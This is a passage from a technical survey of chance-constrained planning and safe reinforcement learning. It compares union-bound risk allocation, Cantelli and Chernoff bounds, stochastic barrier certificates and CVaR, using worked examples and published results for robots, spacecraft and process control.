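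*On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control* (Vitus and Tomlin, 2011) alternates between two convex problems. The first finds the best feedback and path with each time step's share of the risk fixed, and the second finds the best shares with the feedback fixed. Each problem is easy to solve, but alternating between them may not find the best combination of feedback, path and shares.

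In one example, a robot moves in a plane around obstacles with a permitted risk of 15%. The planner minimizes a combination of the robot's final distance from the target and its control effort.

| Method, with optimised feedback | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 0.186 |
| Union bound, equal shares summing to δ | 0.146 |
| Union bound, equal shares raised by bisection | 0.120 |
| Union bound, optimised shares | 0.116 |

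The ellipsoid forced the robot onto a longer route, and the resulting plan failed on only 0.4% of runs. Replacing the ellipsoid with the union bound accounted for somewhat more than half of the total fall in cost from 0.186 to 0.116, and optimising the shares accounted for the rest. Vitus and Tomlin report the gain from optimising the shares as 26% of the final cost, which is equivalent to a 21% reduction from the cost with equal shares.

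The bisection result is perhaps the most useful in practice. Bisection keeps all the shares equal but raises them above δ divided by the number of constraints, until the actual risks, many of which are far below their share, add up to δ. It took 16 rounds, compared with one for optimising the shares, but achieved nearly nine-tenths of the gain. In this example, most of the loss came from unused risk allowance on slack constraints, and an exact division added little.

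Feedback also affected the cost. With a standard tracking controller chosen in advance, the cost was 0.184 because the robot's vertical position was too uncertain for it to take the shorter route.

Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, apply the iterative method to covariance steering, in which the planner controls both the average path and the spread around it, and must bring the spread below a target by the end. They test it on a spacecraft docking with another in 15 four-second steps, with at most a 3% chance of leaving the other craft's line of sight. They report a failure probability of 1.23% with equal shares of the risk and 2.998% with iterative allocation.

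The planner more than doubled the risk of failure but reduced the cost only slightly. An operator who saw both plans would probably choose the one with equal shares, although it uses less than half of the permitted risk.

The figure of 2.998% is also surprisingly close to the risk limit. If it is the overall failure probability, hardly any failed run breaks a constraint more than once, even though the spacecraft flies near the boundary for most of its approach. If it is the sum of the separate risks, the true failure probability is lower. The thrusters also have a hard limit, so the position is not exactly Gaussian and the safety distances are approximate, as Pilipovsky and Tsiotras recognise.

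They also treat the shares as optimal whenever the stopping condition holds, which is when all the constraints bind or none does. This is right for a convex problem when none binds, but the two-step example with two costly distances is a counterexample when all of them bind.

### Robots with many joints

For a robot arm, there is usually no formula for the distance from obstacles that a given share of the risk requires, because the plan is a path through joint angles while the obstacles are in ordinary space. The planner has to estimate the collision risk at each point of the path and adjust the path accordingly.

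*Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner called p-Chekov. It first finds a path that would be collision-free if there were no noise, then estimates the risk at each waypoint from a few carefully chosen sample positions. Where the estimate exceeds the waypoint's share of the permitted risk, the planner pushes the path away from the obstacle. It also moves allowance from slack waypoints to those that exceed their share, in proportion to the excess. Ono and Williams's method needs a plan that already meets all the limits and gives the freed allowance to binding steps, whereas p-Chekov moves allowance in order to find such a plan.

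Dai and colleagues tested the method in simulation on Baxter, a robot with seven-jointed arms, in two tabletop scenes with 500 tasks each. The permitted collision risk was 10%. They ran each plan 100 times and, to allow for random variation, counted it as meeting the limit if at most 15 runs ended in a collision.

| | Table with pole | Table with container |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the plan met the limit | 87.6% | 82.2% |
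| Average collision rate on those tasks | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Average collision rate on the other tasks | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Average planning time | 19 s | 31 s |

A threshold of 15 collisions is generous, since a plan with a true risk of 15% would pass more than half the time. The generous threshold probably makes little difference here, because most plans collided either almost never or almost always. The successful plans used about a hundredth of the 10% allowance, which Dai and colleagues attribute partly to a poor division of the risk among time steps and partly to the small number of sample positions. In the container scene, 4.6% of tasks failed only because of collisions between waypoints.

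Dawson and colleagues replace sampling with a geometric bound. Around each obstacle whose position is uncertain, their planner, SCORA, constructs an enlarged shape that contains the true obstacle with probability 1 − ε. If the robot does not touch this shape, its risk of hitting the obstacle is at most ε. The planner finds the smallest such ε for every step and obstacle, and adds them up. It divides the total allowed risk into δ_env, which limits this sum, and γ, which limits the probability that errors in following the path push the sum above δ_env. The chance of a collision is then at most δ_env + γ. As in convex risk allocation, the optimiser chooses both parts together with the path. The guarantee is not strict, because the optimiser uses a linear approximation of how the risk changes.

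In a parking task that allowed a 20% risk of collision, SCORA's plan collided on 15.5% of 1,000 simulated runs. A version of p-Chekov that Dawson and colleagues had extended to uncertain obstacles collided on 59.1%, although it reported meeting the limit. They blame its risk estimates, which use three sample values per dimension. Dividing the permitted risk differently among time steps cannot correct for a planner that badly underestimates risk.

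The second task involved a mobile arm with ten degrees of freedom and a permitted collision risk of 5%. p-Chekov had to check 59,049 combinations at every waypoint, because it used three values for each of ten dimensions, and it had found no plan after 200 seconds. SCORA took 0.2 seconds and produced a plan that collided on 0.7% of runs. A simpler planner that ignored errors in following the path collided on 5.1%. The paper's text gives the cost of SCORA's plan as 0.12% higher than the simpler planner's, but the costs in its table, 1.97 and 2.21, differ by 12%.

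### What a better division cannot recover

SCORA's plan for the mobile arm left 86% of the permitted risk unused, even though the optimiser could divide it freely among the time steps. Double counting is probably part of the reason. An obstacle that is ten centimetres out of place at one step is still ten centimetres out of place at the next, so it adds to the sum of the per-step risks at every step when the arm is close to it.

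Reallocating the shares among time steps does not remove this conservatism. Even if a plan uses every share in full, its failure probability is only δ divided by the average number of unsafe steps in a failed run. With five such steps, as under policy B, four-fifths of the permitted risk remains unused. A plan can therefore be very conservative even when all its constraints bind.

An uneven division can reduce the double counting indirectly. A run that is unsafe at any step has failed, so p is at least as large as the largest per-step risk. If the shares are 0.045 and 0.005 and both are fully used, p is at least 0.045. With two equal shares, p could be as low as 0.025, and with twenty equal shares it could be as low as 0.0025. The union bound therefore overestimates p only slightly for a plan with one dangerous moment, but can overestimate it greatly for a plan that follows a wall for twenty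 steps.

Ono and Williams's underwater vehicle is closer to the first case, since the planner used much of the permitted risk at the top of an undersea mountain. If the plan used all of its permitted 5%, its failure probability of 3.7% would correspond to about 1.35 unsafe steps per failed run. Li and colleagues' example of two masses on a spring is closer to the second case, since freely chosen shares still left most of the permitted risk unused.

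## Bounding failure by a mean, a variance or an exponential moment

A sum over time steps double counts because the planner treats each step separately. The planner can avoid this by describing the whole run with one random number, such as the total cost or the worst margin Z, and limiting one or two averages of that number. Many distributions share the same averages, so the limit must be strict enough for the worst of them. How strict it must be depends heavily on which averages the planner uses.

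### A limit on the average total cost

Let C be the total safety cost of a run, where no step has a negative cost, and suppose that a run fails if C reaches a budget b. This is also a trajectory chance constraint. The running total never falls, so it reaches b at some point of the run exactly when the final total is at least b. Markov's inequality, which also underlies the limit on the unsafe-step count, gives

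P(C ≥ b) ≤ E[C]/b,

because C/b is never negative and is at least 1 on every failed run. Requiring E[C] ≤ δb therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. With b = 25 and δ = 0.05, the average cost may be at most 1.25.

An expected-cost limit of 25 by itself gives no useful bound on P(C ≥ 25), because Markov's inequality then gives only an upper bound of 1. For example, a policy that has a cost of 26 on 96% of its runs and 0 on the rest meets this limit.

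The limit of 1.25 is exact for a policy with C = 25 on 5% of its runs and C = 0 on the others, but it is far too strict for most other policies. If C had an exponential distribution with mean 1.25, about two runs in a billion would reach 25, and the mean could rise to 8.3 before 5% of runs failed.

### A parabola or an exponential in place of the step

Markov's inequality ignores how much the cost varies between runs. To use the variance, return to the worst margin Z, which is positive exactly when a run fails. Let its mean be −m and its standard deviation σ, so that m is the average distance inside the limit. For any t > 0, the quantity

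Y = (1 + Z/t)²

is never negative and is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ 0. Its average is therefore an upper bound on the failure probability:

p ≤ (σ² + (t − m)²)/t².

The right-hand side is smallest at t = m + σ²/m, which gives

p ≤ σ²/(σ² + m²).

This is Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's. It guarantees p ≤ δ if

m ≥ σ√((1 − δ)/δ).

The parabola wastes some of the allowance because it rises again on the safe side. A run with Z below −2t contributes a value above 1 to the average, even though it is extremely safe. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* also give a version that replaces the parabola with zero wherever Z is below −t. This bound is tighter, but computing it takes more than a mean and a variance, and usually requires samples.

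The Chernoff bound uses the exponential Y = e^(sZ) instead, with any s > 0, so p ≤ E[e^(sZ)]. If Z is Gaussian, this average is exp(−sm + s²σ²/2). The best choice, s = m/σ², gives

p ≤ exp(−m²/(2σ²)), and so the requirement m ≥ σ√(2 ln(1/δ)).

The exponential of a sum is a product, so if a margin is a sum of independent disturbances, the planner can calculate the average exponential of each disturbance and multiply these averages, without simulation. Nemirovski and Shapiro prefer the exponential for this reason, although they show that the piecewise-linear function behind conditional value at risk always gives a tighter bound. The size of their optimisation problem also does not depend on δ. By contrast, they calculate that enforcing the constraint on random samples would take 285,063 samples for 200 decision variables, a 1% allowance and 99% confidence.

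But the worst margin is a maximum over time steps, and the exponential of a maximum does not split into a product. To use the simple formula, a planner has to apply it to each step and add the results, which brings back the double counting.

Sometimes all that is known about the disturbances is that they are independent, average zero and stay within given ranges. Nemirovski and Shapiro give a formula for this case, which for δ = 0.05 sets the margin at 2.45 times the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths of the ranges. If the disturbances are uniformly distributed over those ranges, this margin is 4.24 standard deviations of their sum, nearly as large as the one Cantelli's inequality requires.

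### Three margins for the same allowance

Suppose that Z is Gaussian and δ = 0.05. A maximum over many steps is rarely exactly Gaussian, but this assumption makes the three requirements easy to compare.

| Information used | Required distance, m | Failure probability if Z is Gaussian | Highest failure probability for any distribution with this mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | 1.645σ | 5% | 27% |
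| Exponential moment (Chernoff) | 2.45σ | 0.72% | 14% |
| Mean and variance (Cantelli) | 4.36σ | 0.00065% | 5% |

If the policy is allowed to fail in one run in 20, it fails in about one in 140 with Chernoff's margin and about one in 150,000 with Cantelli's.

Most of Cantelli's extra distance comes from the left side of the parabola, which counts only safe runs. Cutting that side off, as in the Stanford version, lowers the required distance for a Gaussian Z from 4.36σ to 2.17σ and raises the failure probability to 1.5%. Stanford tested this version on a problem with five variables and ten random constraints, which had to hold jointly with probability 90%. The solution failed on about 4% of 10,000 test samples, so it left about 60% of the 10% allowance unused.

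The gap between the margins widens as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks. At δ = 0.001 the margin is 3.09σ for a known Gaussian, 3.72σ for Chernoff and 31.6σ for Cantelli, so the assumption about the tails determines nearly all of it. The Stanford slides call a required probability of 99.9% meaningless unless the designer is sure about the tails of the distribution.

### When the large margin is justified

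Cantelli's margin is exact for the distribution in which 95% of runs have Z = −4.59σ and the other 5% just reach the limit. This distribution has mean −4.36σ and standard deviation σ. The parabola equals 0 for the safe runs and 1 for the others, so its average, which is the bound, is exactly 5%. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be lower, because it must also hold for this distribution.

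A designer who knows only the mean and variance therefore loses nothing by using Cantelli's inequality. *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) similarly states that requiring a linear constraint to hold with a given probability for every distribution with a certain mean and covariance is equivalent to a single convex constraint.

The worst case resembles a machine that behaves almost identically on every run except the few in which a sensor drops out, so nearly all the variance comes from the failures. A designer who assumed a Gaussian and kept 1.645 standard deviations of clearance could face a failure probability of up to 27%.

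Cantelli's guarantee holds for any distribution, but only with the true mean and variance. In practice the designer must estimate them, which is hardest in the case that justifies the large margin. If the machine fails on 5% of runs, there is about an 8% chance that 50 test runs contain no failure. The estimated variance is then zero, and almost any clearance seems sufficient. If it fails on 0.1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that even 1,000 test runs contain no failure.

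*Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (2026) uses approximate moments and accounts for proven bounds on the errors in the mean and variance. It limits the share of agents in an unsafe region at a given time, and Cantelli's margin can be small in this setting. If 1,000 agents move independently and each is unsafe with probability 2%, the standard deviation of the unsafe share is only 0.44 percentage points. A margin of 4.36 standard deviations is then 1.9 percentage points.

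### Cantelli's inequality in reinforcement learning

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses Cantelli's inequality to train policies whose total cost C should exceed a budget on at most 2% of runs. The inequality guarantees this only if the average cost is at least seven standard deviations below the budget.

A learning algorithm needs costs that add up over steps. The variance of C is not such a sum, but it can be computed from the averages of C and C², and C² can be written as a sum over steps if the state includes the running total. When the total so far is y and the next step has cost c, the square of the total rises by c² + 2yc. The algorithm can treat this increase as the cost of the step and learn the average of C² in the usual way.

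Tangri and Calliess argue that the main benefit is a less noisy training signal. A direct estimate of the failure probability depends on the failed runs, which make up about 20 in every 1,000 when that probability is at its limit. Estimates of the mean and variance use every run with nonzero cost. This advantage disappears when most runs have zero cost, as when the only cost comes from a rare crash.

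They trained policies on three simulated tasks, with 30 random seeds each. In EcoAnt a walking robot has a limited battery, in PointGoal a robot steers around hazards, and in IcyLake an agent crosses a grid with icy tiles. The comparison below is with an algorithm that limits the measured failure frequency directly.

| | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, Cantelli | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
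| Failure rate, direct limit | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Seeds that met the 2% limit, Cantelli | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| Seeds that met the 2% limit, direct limit | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Reward, Cantelli | 81 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Reward, direct limit | 203 | 12.1 | 0.96 |

The Cantelli version was conservative on average, but on two of the tasks about one seed in eight still broke the limit. The policies it is compared with failed too often, so using the Cantelli bound does not account for all of its lower reward. A method based on conditional value at risk is a fairer comparison on PointGoal, where it met the limit on the same share of seeds and earned a reward of 6.4. The estimates are noisy enough that the difference in reward between these two methods could be due to chance.

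The policies for EcoAnt and PointGoal did not satisfy Cantelli's constraint, which required the average cost to lie at least seven standard deviations below the budget. Their average costs lay only about 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below it, and Tangri and Calliess report that every seed ended in violation of the constraint. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that the failure rates are at most about 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were lower because the bound was loose, which compensated for the failure to enforce the constraint on these two tasks. On IcyLake, most seeds satisfied the constraint with some margin.

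These distances also show how badly a Gaussian assumption can fail. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would exceed the budget about once in a billion runs on EcoAnt and once in ten million on PointGoal. The measured rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively. The PointGoal rate of 1.1% was within a factor of four of Cantelli's worst case, so a margin far larger than a Gaussian would need was close to what this task needed.

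### A batch process with three constraints

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) combines Cantelli's inequality with the union bound. The paper simulates a tank of microalgae that produce lutein, a pigment. The controller sets the light and the inflow of nitrate once a day for six days. It must satisfy constraints on biomass, nitrate and the ratio of product to biomass, all throughout the batch, with probability 99.9%.

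The controller learns on a statistical model fitted to 32 simulated batches. The method divides the 0.1% allowance equally among the constraints, giving each about 0.033%. Cantelli's inequality then sets a back-off, the distance the average state must keep from each boundary. At 0.033%, the back-off is about 55 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 for a known Gaussian.

Mowbray and colleagues recognise that such margins are overly conservative. They multiply each back-off by a factor between 0 and 1 and tune the three factors by repeatedly training and simulating the controller. Any factor below 1 gives up Cantelli's guarantee, so the evidence for safety comes from the simulations. Even with factors of 1, the guarantee would have been incomplete, because the method divides the allowance among the constraints but not among the days. The bounds therefore add up to 0.6% over six days, not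 0.1%.

The final controller broke no constraint in 500 runs on the fitted model and 500 on the simulated process. The worst runs on the fitted model came very close to the boundary, so the tuning had evidently removed much of the excess margin. But 500 runs without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The lower bound of 1.0 that Mowbray and colleagues report for the probability of satisfaction must therefore be rounded.

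The controller's objective value was 15.23, about 8% lower than that of a plan optimised without regard to uncertainty, but that plan satisfied all the constraints on only 5% to 7% of runs. A controller that re-optimised its plan every day, also ignoring uncertainty, satisfied them on 15% of runs and had an objective value of 11.58. Neither comparison isolates how much using Cantelli's inequality reduces the objective value. That would require a comparison with a controller that has the same measured safety but a different kind of margin.

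### Bounds that cover every step at once

Cantelli's inequality can cover a whole run only if the planner knows the mean and variance of the worst margin, which are hard to calculate from a model. A different approach follows a quantity W_t that is never negative and whose expected next value is never higher than its current one. Mathematicians call this a nonnegative supermartingale. Ville's inequality says that, for any a > 0,

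P(W_t ≥ a at some time t) ≤ W_0/a.

A gambler who starts with one coin, plays fair games and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 coins. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average final holding is still at most one coin, and every run that reaches 20 ends with at least 20 coins, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. Ville's inequality is Markov's inequality applied in this way to the value at the stopping time. It covers any number of steps without adding up the risks of the individual steps.

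A stochastic barrier certificate applies this idea to safety. It is a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average while the system is safe. Until the first unsafe step, B(s_t) + c(T − t) is then a nonnegative supermartingale, so

p ≤ B(s_0) + cT.

With B(s_0) = 0.01, c = 0.004 and T = 10, the certificate proves that the failure probability is at most 5%. This form of the bound goes back to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s, and *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that most existing certificates for stochastic systems rely on it. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) uses such bounds to design feedback controllers that keep the failure probability below a user-specified level.

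A certificate that may also depend on time can give a bound with no conservatism. The best choice is the probability of failing in the remaining steps, which exact dynamic programming computes. For policy B, this choice gives the true failure probability, which is a fifth of the sum over steps. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* shows that, at every stage, a valid certificate is an upper bound on the probability of failing in the remaining steps. How conservative the bound is therefore depends on how closely the functions a solver can search match that probability.

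A suitable function can be hard to find. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that the supermartingale condition can be restrictive when it must hold at every step. The paper's more flexible k-inductive and interpolation-inspired certificates can use simpler functions and prove higher safety probabilities.

Certificates can also weaken quickly as runs get longer. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) starts from a function h that is negative in unsafe states and never exceeds some maximum M. In a simple case, the expected next value of h is at least αh, with α slightly below 1, and the argument gives

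p ≤ 1 − (h(s_0)/M) × α^T.

With α = 0.99 and the best possible starting state, the bound is 9.6% for ten steps and 63% for a hundred, regardless of how large the noise is. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) replaces Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which also uses limits on the size and variance of the change at each step. The resulting guarantees can be tighter, though the paper says they are not necessarily tight.

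An exponential supermartingale also makes use of the size of the noise. Suppose that a vehicle's deviation X_t is a sum of independent Gaussian disturbances, each with standard deviation σ, and that there is a wall at distance d. For any s > 0, exp(sX_t − s²σ²t/2) keeps the same average at every step. Applying Ville's inequality with the best s gives

P(X_t ≥ d for some t up to T) ≤ exp(−d²/(2σ²T)).

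This bound equals the Chernoff bound for the last step alone, but it covers the whole run. For δ = 0.05, the wall must be 2.45 end-of-run standard deviations away, however finely the planner divides the time. A union bound that splits δ equally among the steps already requires a larger distance for ten steps, and requires 3.89 standard deviations for a thousand. In continuous time, the reflection principle gives the exact requirement as 1.96, and a vehicle that keeps 2.45 fails on about 1.4% of runs.

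## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

Cantelli's inequality uses only a mean and a variance, but a planner that can simulate runs can use the whole distribution. It can select the worst runs and limit the average of the worst margin, Z, over only those runs. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called average value at risk.

### Value at risk and its conditional version

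The value at risk, VaR_δ(Z), is the smallest number that Z exceeds with probability at most δ. The trajectory chance constraint is therefore the same as VaR_δ(Z) ≤ 0. CVaR_δ(Z) is the average of Z over the worst fraction δ of runs, and it is never smaller than VaR_δ(Z). Some authors label both quantities by 1 − δ, so a "95% CVaR" usually means the average over the worst 5%.

Suppose that a vehicle's worst margin takes one of four values, and that δ = 0.05.

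| Worst margin, Z | Share of all runs | Part that belongs to the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| +1 m (failure) | 2% | 2% |
| −0.5 m | 2% | 2% |
| −1 m | 6% | 1% |
| −3 m | 90% | none |

The value at risk is −1 m, because Z is above −1 m on only 4% of runs but above any lower number on at least 10%. The CVaR is (2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1)/5 = 0. This plan fails on 2% of runs and only just passes the test CVaR_δ(Z) ≤ 0. If the failed runs went 2 m past the boundary instead of 1 m, the plan would still fail on 2% of runs, but its CVaR would be 0.4 m and it would not pass the test.

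### Where the bound comes from

As the quantity Y whose average bounds the failure probability, take Y = max(1 + Z/t, 0) for some t > 0. It is zero for runs that stay at least t inside the boundary and rises in a straight line from there, reaching 1 at the boundary. Averaging over runs gives

p ≤ E[max(Z + t, 0)]/t for every t > 0.

The right-hand side is at most δ exactly when

−t + E[max(Z + t, 0)]/δ ≤ 0.

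A plan passes if this holds for at least one t, so the planner should use the t that makes the left-hand side smallest. Writing τ for −t, that smallest value is

min over τ of τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)]/δ,

and this is CVaR_δ(Z). To see why, note that the slope of the expression in τ is 1 − P(Z > τ)/δ, which changes sign at the value at risk. With τ at that point, the expression equals the value at risk plus the average excess over it within the worst fraction δ of runs, which is the average of those runs.

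Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), used this formula for investment portfolios. The formula is practical because the optimiser treats τ as a decision variable, so it doesn't need to sort the outcomes or find the quantile first. The solution also gives the value at risk.

For the vehicle above, the best t is 1 m. Y is then 2 on the failed runs, 0.5 on the near misses at −0.5 m, and 0 on all other runs, so its average is exactly 5%. The plan leaves three percentage points of the allowance unused, two because the failures are deep and one because of the near misses.

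### In what sense the bound is the tightest

Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no other function ψ in their family gives a tighter bound. Any such ψ is convex with ψ(0) = 1, so it never falls below its tangent at zero, 1 + az, where a is the slope. It is also never negative, so it never falls below max(1 + az, 0). The slope a only rescales t, which the planner already optimises, so the choice of a doesn't affect the bound.

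Other convex approximations can permit settings that CVaR rules out, so the common summary of this result, "CVaR is the tightest convex approximation", claims too much. In the example of the vehicle with two gusts, the permitted settings at δ = 0.05 are x = 0 and x = 1. Let Z be x in the left gust, 1 − x in the right gust and far below zero otherwise. At x = 0, the worst 5% of runs consist of 4% with Z = 1 and 1% with Z = 0, so the CVaR is 0.8. It is also 0.8 at x = 1, and its minimum, at the midpoint, is 0.5. The CVaR limit therefore rules out every setting, while the constraint x ≤ 0, which is also convex and conservative, permits x = 0.

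*On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) makes the more careful claim that, for designers who guard against every distribution close to their data, CVaR is the best within a class of approximations that have only a few parameters. *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* (2020) presents convex approximations as improvements on CVaR. They cap the objective value, find the decision with the smallest average violation under that cap, and check how likely that decision is to violate the constraint. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that CVaR often gives significantly worse objective values than mixed-integer formulations, which choose which sampled outcomes may violate the constraint but take much longer to solve.

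Rescaling the margin can recover some of the loss. Whether a run fails depends only on the sign of Z, but the CVaR also depends on its size. In the four-outcome example, multiplying the margin of the failed runs by 0.1 leaves the failure probability at 2% and lowers the CVaR from 0 to −0.36 m. The constraint stays convex if the planner fixes the factors before it optimises. Earlier researchers tuned one factor for each constraint, and *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) uses factors for individual scenarios. The best factors are hard to choose in advance because they depend on which scenarios will fail under the finished plan.

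### Gaussian and heavy tails

If Z is Gaussian with mean −m and standard deviation σ, the CVaR limit requires

m ≥ σ × φ(z)/δ, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

For δ = 0.05, this margin is 2.06σ, compared with 1.645σ for the exact chance constraint and 2.45σ for Chernoff's bound. The failure probability is then 1.96%, about two-fifths of the allowed 5%.

The factor of 2.06 is valid only for a Gaussian. For other distributions with the same mean and variance, up to 19% of runs could fail at that distance. To satisfy the CVaR limit for every distribution with a given mean and variance, a designer needs 4.36σ, the same as with Cantelli's inequality. CVaR is therefore tighter than Cantelli only when the designer knows more about the distribution than its mean and variance.

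Heavier tails widen the gap between CVaR and the exact limit. Suppose a random load X must stay below a capacity c, so Z = X − c. The exact limit requires a capacity of VaR_δ(X), and the CVaR limit requires CVaR_δ(X). In the table, a power law with exponent γ means that P(X > x) falls in proportion to x^(−γ).

| Distribution of the load | Extra capacity, δ = 5% | Extra capacity, δ = 0.1% | Share of allowance used, δ = 5% |
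|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean zero | 25% | 9% | 39% |
| Exponential | 33% | 14% | 37% |
| Power law, γ = 3 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Power law, γ = 2 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Power law, γ = 1.5 | 200% | 200% | 19% |

If γ is 1 or less, the average of the worst outcomes is infinite and no capacity satisfies the CVaR limit.

*The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) proves a general version of this pattern for single decisions about resources, such as how much supply capacity to install in an electricity network, as the allowance shrinks towards zero. The extra cost of using CVaR becomes negligible relative to the total when the tails are light, but when they are heavy, the CVaR solution costs more than the optimum by a constant factor, which grows as the tails get heavier. The CVaR solution is also roughly proportional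 to the true optimum, so a simple line search can bring it close.

"Negligible" here refers to the difference in cost. With a Gaussian load and δ = 0.1%, the policy still uses only 38% of its allowed failure probability, so it is very conservative in terms of failures even though its cost hardly changes.

### Which quantity to average

The meaning of a CVaR constraint depends on which quantity it averages. For a trajectory chance constraint, the natural choice is the worst margin over the run, Z. Because Z covers every step, the planner needs no union bound, and five consecutive unsafe steps count as one failure. A separate CVaR limit at each time step, like a separate probability limit, does not directly limit the risk of the whole run.

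Many learning algorithms instead limit the CVaR of the accumulated cost, C. The constraint CVaR_δ(C) ≤ b guarantees that C exceeds b on at most a fraction δ of runs. If each unsafe step adds 1 to C and b = 25, a policy can satisfy this constraint and still be unsafe for 20 steps on every run.

Lowering the threshold to just under 1 limits the failure probability, but it brings back the sum over time steps. If at most a fraction δ of runs fail, the worst fraction δ includes all the failures, so CVaR_δ(K) = E[K]/δ. Requiring CVaR_δ(K) to be just under 1 is then almost the same as requiring E[K] ≤ δ. A threshold of exactly 1 guarantees nothing, because a policy with one unsafe step on every run would satisfy it.

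The failure indicator is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, and its CVaR is min(p/δ, 1). Requiring this CVaR to be at most zero, by analogy with the worst margin, forbids all failure. Requiring it to be below 1 is equivalent to the original constraint with a strict inequality, so CVaR adds nothing here.

For policies A and B, suppose that failed runs cross the boundary by 0.2 m and all other runs stay 1 m inside it.

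| CVaR over the worst 5% of | Policy A | Policy B | Value needed to guarantee p ≤ 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst margin, Z | −0.04 m | −0.52 m | at most 0 |
| Unsafe-step count, K | 0.8 | 2.0 | below 1 |
| Failure indicator | 0.8 | 0.4 | below 1 |

With the worst margin, both policies pass, and B passes by more, as it should. But policy A would not pass if its failures went 0.3 m past the boundary.

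CVaR is convex in the loss. It is also convex in the decision variables when the margin is convex in them, as with linear dynamics and a convex safe region. Convexity in the decision variables generally fails when the vehicle has to go round an obstacle, and it fails when those variables are the weights of a neural network. An optimiser may then find only a local solution, but that solution still meets the original chance constraint if its true CVaR is at most zero.

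Randomising between whole policies can break the CVaR limit even when each policy meets it. Suppose one policy has Z = 3 on 2.5% of runs and Z = −3 on the rest, while another always has Z = 0. Both have a CVaR of zero at δ = 0.05. Choosing between them by coin toss gives Z = 3 on 1.25% of runs, Z = 0 on 50% and Z = −3 on the rest, so the CVaR rises to 0.75, even though only 1.25% of runs fail.

Mixing the two policies causes trouble because they use different values of t. If t is fixed, E[max(Z + t, 0)] ≤ tδ is an ordinary expected-cost limit, and mixing is harmless. The cost of each step is then the amount by which it raises max(Z + t, 0), where Z is the worst margin so far. The state has to include Z, which is an extra number rather than the single bit needed for the safety flag.

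### Planning on sampled trajectories

Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, apply CVaR to the worst margin over a whole run. They draw M samples of everything uncertain, including parameters that stay fixed during a run, such as a drone's payload. Each sample turns a candidate sequence of commands into one definite trajectory. The constraint then needs one extra variable y_i for each sample:

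y_i ≥ 0 and y_i ≥ g − τ at every time step of trajectory i,

with Mδτ + y_1 + … + y_M ≤ 0.

These inequalities are smooth if g is, so standard solvers can handle them. A sampled version of the original probability constraint would count failures, and a count has no useful gradient for a solver. The samples can have any distribution and any dependence over time, so the method needs neither Gaussian noise nor a union bound. A finer time grid doesn't inflate the risk estimate, because the method takes the maximum over time steps instead of summing over them as the union bound does.

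Lew and colleagues compared it with a planner that uses the union bound, optimises the risk allocation and treats the state as approximately Gaussian. In one task, a drone with an uncertain payload flies between obstacles of uncertain shape, and in another, a car keeps its distance from a pedestrian whose reaction to the car is uncertain. The table gives medians over 30 repetitions with M = 50, and the failure rates come from 10,000 new samples.

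| Task and allowance | Failures, CVaR | Failures, risk allocation | Cost, CVaR | Cost, risk allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 5% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Drone, 10% | 5.6% | 2.3% | 54.0 | 61.8 |
| Drone, 30% | 11.7% | 6.0% | 46.0 | 50.7 |
| Car, 1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 56.3 | 60.2 |
| Car, 5% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 53.5 | 55.0 |
| Car, 10% | 3.1% | 1.2% | 50.9 | 52.5 |

CVaR used more of the allowance in every row and had a lower cost in all but one. Its cost was 9% to 13% lower for the drone at the two larger allowances and 3% to 6% lower for the car. The baseline differs from CVaR in using both a union bound and a Gaussian approximation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from dropping the union bound.

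For the drone at the 5% level, the baseline was safer and had a lower objective value, which does not fit Lew and colleagues' description of it as overly conservative. One likely reason is the sample size. The worst 5% of 50 trajectories is only two and a half trajectories, so the plan depends heavily on which extreme cases were sampled. CVaR's sensitivity to the depth of a collision may also have contributed.

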